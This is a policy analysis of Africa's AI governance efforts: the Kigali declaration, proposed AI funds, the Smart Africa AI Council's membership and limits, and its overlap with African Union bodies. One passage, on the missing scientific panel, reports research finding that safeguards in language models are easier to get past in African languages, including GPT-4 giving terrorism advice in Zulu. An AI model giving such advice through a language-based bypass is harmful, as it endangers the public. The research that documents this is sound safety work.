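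A pooled fund does have a good rationale. Gomera reported that Donald Kaberuka, a former president of the African Development Bank (AfDB), argued in Kigali that the world has plenty of capital and that the problem is directing it to Africa. Pension funds in rich countries rarely look at small deals, because checking a $2 million investment can take nearly as much work as checking a $50 million one. A pooled fund could bundle many small projects and do the checking once.

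Governments also have reasons to hesitate. News Ghana reports that public debt averaged 66% of GDP across the continent in 2024 and that more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. Governments may also doubt that they would get their share, since four countries (Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt) received over 83% of AI startup funding in the first quarter of 2025. If the fund backed only the most promising companies, poorer states might subsidise richer ones. It could reserve money for each region, but private investors might then expect lower returns and stay away.

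Meanwhile, the AfDB and UNDP launched their own programme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, in Nairobi in February 2026, with a target of up to $10 billion by 2035. In October they were still inviting governments, investors and philanthropies to join. They plan to start with five countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027, according to UNDP (2026). In each country they would look for ways to raise productivity, prepare projects for financing and bring investors together.

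UNDP describes this as "orchestrating" $1 billion a year, so much of the money would have to come from others. The jobs target has already fallen from 40 million at the launch to 25 million in October. UNDP also links the initiative to a $1 trillion increase in Africa's GDP, but that is the AfDB's projection for AI adoption across the continent, and the $10 billion could account for only part of it. In November the bank warned that Africa was getting only limited benefits from the global boom in AI investment (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*).

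East African ministers made similar promises for their region in Kigali on 1 April 2026. Benamara (2026), in *East African Community Unveils Regional Framework to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence Development*, reported that ministers for science, ICT, education and East African affairs adopted a declaration on AI. Ingabire was expected to open the conference, according to Burundi Times' *East Africa AI Conference 2026*. The bloc's states agreed to create a fund with public and private money, train AI systems on East African data and keep that data on regional infrastructure, according to Kampala Post's *EAC Countries Agree to Create Regional AI Fund, Push for Digital Sovereignty*.

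Nkurunziza wrote in *The EAC Multi-Million AI Fund* that the states had "launched" the fund, but states can agree to create a fund without putting money in it. AlgeriaTech lists the DRC and Tanzania among the eight states that adopted the declaration. If that is right, their absence from the 2025 text probably did not reflect an objection in principle to sharing AI infrastructure.

In November 2025, the United Arab Emirates committed $1 billion to AI infrastructure and services in Africa (Amonimo, 2025, *UAE Commits $1 Billion to Transform Africa's AI Infrastructure at G20 Summit*). This pledge is firmer than the $60 billion target because it has a named donor. But a government that accepts the money may become more dependent on a foreign partner, which the signatories in Kigali said they wanted to avoid.

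A year later Akinwumi Adesina, another former AfDB president, proposed a $10 billion fund for advanced AI. The fund would anchor an effort to raise $50 billion over ten years for science, technology and industry, according to *Former AfDB President Adesina Proposes $10bn To Fund Africa's AI Technology* (Odoh, 2026). Adesina can no longer commit the bank's money. Adding his figure to the others would be a mistake, because these plans would probably seek money from many of the same banks, foundations and investors.

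Ingabire signed a much smaller agreement during the Kigali summit, in which the Gates Foundation promised $7.5 million over three years for the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which helps spread AI tools in health, agriculture and education. The sum is one 8,000th of the $60 billion, but the agreement specified a donor, a recipient and a period. The hub has since had a director, so at least some of the money has probably arrived. According to CIPESA, the foundation planned similar centres in Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal within a year.

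## Can the Africa AI Council coordinate governments it cannot bind?

The signatories of the Kigali declaration also endorsed an Africa AI Council, a group of fifteen advisers, including Ingabire, meant to help governments work together on plans like these. The council can make recommendations, but no government has to follow them. Its members have been in place for a little over a year, and none of their recommendations appear to be public yet.

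### How Smart Africa set it up

Smart Africa announced the council in Rabat on 4 February 2025 and planned to present its members at the Kigali summit in April, according to TechAfrica News (2025). On 3 April, the first day of the summit, the alliance's steering committee approved the council's creation but named no members, and Smart Africa missed its planned date for presenting them. *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council* (Njoya, 2025) quotes the committee's communiqué, which gave the council the job of leading "continental coordination" on computing, data, skills, industrial uses of AI and governance.

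The committee told Smart Africa's staff to consult member states and bring a plan for running the council to the alliance's next Transform Africa Summit. CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council* gave the place and date as Kigali in July, but Smart Africa held the summit in Conakry, Guinea, where Kagame appeared on a panel on 12 November, according to Sugira's *One year later, Africa’s AI drive shifts toward execution*. It is unclear whether the staff presented their plan there.

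Meanwhile Smart Africa invited nominations, with a deadline of 12 September. More than 400 people of 57 nationalities applied, so at least a few came from outside Africa. Smart Africa chose the members with the AU Commission and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and allAfrica carried the list on 18 November:

| Member | Position at appointment |
|---|---|
| Sid Ali Zerrouki | Minister, Algeria |
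| Boukar Michel | Minister, Chad |
| William Kabogo | Minister, Kenya |
| Bosun Tijani | Minister, Nigeria |
| Paula Ingabire | Minister, Rwanda |
| Cina Lawson | Minister, Togo |
| Tatenda Mavetera | Minister, Zimbabwe |
| Paulin Basinga | Africa director, Gates Foundation |
| Karim Beguir | Founder and chief executive, InstaDeep (an AI company) |
| Yasser Shaker | Chief executive, Orange Middle East and Africa (telecoms) |
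| Chenai Chair | Director, Masakhane African Languages Hub |
| Akua Gyekye | Head of government affairs for Africa, Microsoft |
| Vukosi Marivate | Professor of data science, University of Pretoria |
| Walid Naffati | Chief executive and editor, Tunisie Haut Débit (technology news) |
| Alex Okosi | Managing director for sub-Saharan Africa, Google |

Smart Africa calls the eight people who are not ministers "independent", which can only mean independent of governments. Gyekye's job, for instance, is to represent Microsoft to African governments.

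### Who decides what

The council's mandate is to give "strategic, actionable recommendations". The declaration, as AI Expo Africa reproduces it, puts the council under Smart Africa's steering committee, which the AU Commission and the ITU co-chair. Graphic Online's *Smart Africa Chief Lacina Koné to headline Pan African AI summit* instead puts it under the continent's ICT ministers. The difference matters little because neither body can change national law.

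If the council recommended common rules for sharing hospital data, the steering committee could adopt the proposal and Smart Africa's board of heads of state could endorse it, but Kenya would still have to change its own rules. Ingabire could help write the recommendation, review it on the steering committee, where she sits as Rwanda's ICT minister, and then take it to Rwanda's cabinet. That gives the council a quick route into one government, but she would be reviewing advice she had helped to give.

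### What the council has done

The council's members first met in person in early 2026 at MWC Barcelona, a mobile phone industry trade fair. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reported that Didier Nkurikiyimfura, Smart Africa's director for emerging technologies and AI, described progress on coordinating policy, training people and building partnerships. The article mentions no specific decision.

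The council does not seem to have published a budget or minutes either, and there is no public record of anything Ingabire has said or led there. The members may have advised some governments privately, but other governments cannot follow advice they have not seen, and outsiders cannot check who acted on it.

Before the council's members took their seats, Qhala, the Kenyan company that helped with the declaration, was preparing a toolkit on AI governance, an index of how ready countries are to supply AI talent, and a framework for a pan-African research centre, according to ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council*. It is unclear whether Qhala finished any of them.

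The latest addition is the AI Leaders Collective, which Smart Africa launched in Kigali on 1 December 2026 with the Digital Impact Alliance, its partner in a data policy network for the past six years. The collective will bring together officials, researchers and companies to help the council's six working groups, which cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, governance and investment, which was not among the first five pillars. It will work in short "sprints", each on one question from a working group. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) notes that Smart Africa has not given dates for the first sprints or explained how it will select participants.

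The format is promising because a narrow question is easier to answer and check than a broad one. For example, a sprint might address how a clinic in Togo can lawfully send scans to a laboratory in Nigeria. It is far too early to expect results.

### The missing scientific panel

The declaration's signatories endorsed another body, an African AI Scientific Panel. Its experts, from Africa and the diaspora, would promote research on AI's risks, opportunities and economic effects in Africa, and give policymakers a "knowledge base". The declaration sets no date or budget for the panel and makes nobody responsible for creating it, and there is no sign that it exists.

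Yilma and Wodajo saw "little novelty" in the proposal, because UN members had already agreed to create an international panel with a similar role. The UN announced that panel in February 2026, and the panel's preliminary report was out by July, according to Munga (2026) in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance*.

An African panel could still be useful if it produced evidence that a global one would not. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, report that language models make more false claims in African languages than in English, and that users can get past their safeguards more easily in those languages. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on terrorism when asked in Zulu. GPT-4 is now an old model, so such tests would need repeating on current ones.

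### The case for a body without powers

Lacina Koné, who runs Smart Africa, argued at a UN-backed conference in 2025 that no African country can build AI alone, and that the council would let governments align their policies and pool their resources. He saw this as urgent because Africa has gained about a billion people since 1980, but its schools, hospitals and banks have not grown at the same rate. He said AI could bring some of those services to people in their own languages (Internet Governance Forum, *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*, 2025).

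An advisory council can also start quickly. Smart Africa named the council's members about seven months after approving it, while the AU's convention on data protection took nine years to come into force. The comparison slightly favors the council, though, because naming members doesn't create legal duties as bringing a treaty into force does.

The council also gives seven ministers direct access to experts like Marivate and Beguir, whom few ICT ministries could hire. If those seven ministers adopted the same rules on data transfers, the rules would cover only 21 of the 1,431 pairs of African countries. The economic effect could be proportionally much larger, because Nigeria and Kenya are two of the continent's main technology markets, and other countries might copy rules that worked there.

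Wiaterek and her co-authors argued that a regional approach would also save time on safety. Recommendations for building national AI governance often allow a year or two, or longer, and many countries lack specialists. Wiaterek and her co-authors wanted the council to convene a working group on safety and security immediately, using experts already in Africa, and then set up a permanent task force to check AI models in use on the continent. The working group could also have represented Africa in the international network of AI safety institutes.

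None of the council's six working groups is specifically about safety, though the governance group could take it up. This looks like a missed opportunity, because some safety work doesn't require power over any government. For example, testing whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Hausa as in English takes specialists and money.

### The case against it

The council's advice may not be enough. Yilma and Wodajo argue that African policymakers will be settling for less than other regions if they do not follow their AI strategies with robust governance. A council that recommends more policies could add to those strategies without strengthening governance.

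The Broadband Commission, an advisory body in which the ITU took part, is a useful precedent. Munga reports that it made more than seventy recommendations over fifteen years and helped start a project to connect schools to the internet. But it missed several of its main targets, and only 36% of Africans are online. Supporters of the AI council can reply that governments also ignore treaties, and that countries often want advice they can adapt. *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* (Munga and Quansah, 2025) reports that participants in a ministerial discussion during the Kigali summit supported harmonisation but warned against "copy-pasting". Munga and Quansah call the council "pivotal", but they are not entirely disinterested, because their employer, the Carnegie Endowment, organised the discussion with Smart Africa and has helped develop the council's strategy.

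Overlap with the AU is a more immediate problem. About six weeks after the Kigali summit, the AU held its own AI dialogue in Addis Ababa, with participants from more than 40 countries, according to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025). The AU also has its own AI advisory group, which its Peace and Security Council called for in June 2024 (African Union, 2025). In February 2026, the AU's heads of state appointed Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as their "champion" for AI and digital health (Africa CDC, 2026).

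The advisory group deals with governance, peace and security, so it need not compete with Smart Africa's council. But in its April *Communiqué* (2026), the African Union Peace and Security Council went well beyond those subjects, asking the AU Commission to speed up an African fund for AI infrastructure and startups and to explore a centre of excellence for research and policy coordination. The communiqué does not mention Smart Africa, the AI council or the $60 billion fund, even though the AU had signed the declaration announcing that fund a year earlier. The two funds may still turn out to be the same.

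Dersso and Habu (2026) warned in *From Optimism to AI Realism* that policy could fragment within the AU system alone. Other bodies add to the confusion. The similarly named Africa Public Interest AI Council appeared in October 2026 and will advise governments on public participation, local languages and data ownership, according to Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* The East African Community has its own draft strategy, and Kagame co-chairs the ITU's new global AI commission. A small ministry with two AI specialists cannot follow all of this properly.

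Smart Africa's best reply is that the AU Commission co-chairs the steering committee and helped choose the AI Council's members. That should let the Commission spot duplication early, but the Peace and Security Council still asked for another fund.

Thirteen AU states are also outside Smart Africa, and 35 of the alliance's 42 members have no minister on the AI council. But 52 states endorsed the council in the Kigali declaration, including at least ten outside the alliance. These states might use the council's advice if they had access to it.

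### Donors, companies and competition for investment

ITWeb Africa reports that the Gates Foundation gave Qhala start-up funding to help develop the council's strategic plan. The foundation's Africa director now has a seat on the council, as do executives from Google, Microsoft and Orange. If the council discussed whether governments should keep public data in African-owned data centres, some members' employers would have a commercial interest in the outcome. The council does not seem to have published any rules on conflicts of interest.

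Neema Iyer, who founded the Ugandan organisation Pollicy, spoke at the same conference as Koné and urged civil society to track who funds AI in Africa and what foreign companies want from it. She also asked who was missing from such discussions, and mentioned trade unions and women's rights organisations, neither of which has a seat on the council.

Koné had argued earlier in the same session that private companies should provide some of the money for African AI, and that governments should make it easier for them to invest. The AU has corporate ties too. Its Commission signed an agreement with Google in February 2026 on AI and digital skills and infrastructure, according to CIO Africa's *AUC signs partnership with Google to advance Africa’s AI digital capacity*. Such ties are common, but the council could still publish its members' interests and ask them to stay out of decisions that affect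 their employers.

Governments have conflicting interests too. Munga and Quansah report that Cassava planned to spend up to $720 million on its data centres with Nvidia. Of the five countries it chose for them, only Kenya and Nigeria have ministers on the council. The other five ministers, including Ingabire, have good reason to want the next centre in their own countries, so they may agree on shared computing but disagree about where to build it.

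The council at least gives Chad and Togo a chance to bargain with Kenya and Nigeria. Its eight independent members could also favour the site that would serve the most people, but some work for companies that make such investments.

### Kigali and the conflict with the DRC

The conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo has damaged regional cooperation elsewhere. In 2025 Rwanda announced that it would leave the Economic Community of Central African States, an 11-member bloc, after a dispute over the conflict kept it from taking its turn as president, DW reported. The DRC's government said the other members had acknowledged Rwandan aggression and had ordered Rwanda to withdraw its troops.

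No source documents a similar effect on the AI council. Leaving Rwanda aside, the DRC was the only member of the bloc that did not sign the Kigali declaration. The other nine signed, and one of them, Chad, has a minister on the council. Council members also do not always have to travel to Rwanda, as the meeting in Barcelona shows.

A government on bad terms with Rwanda might still hesitate to rely on an alliance whose secretariat is in Kigali and whose board is chaired by Kagame. Fewer than half of Smart Africa's members sent anyone to the ICT ministers' meeting in Kigali, but nobody has published the reasons, and travel costs could explain some of the absences.
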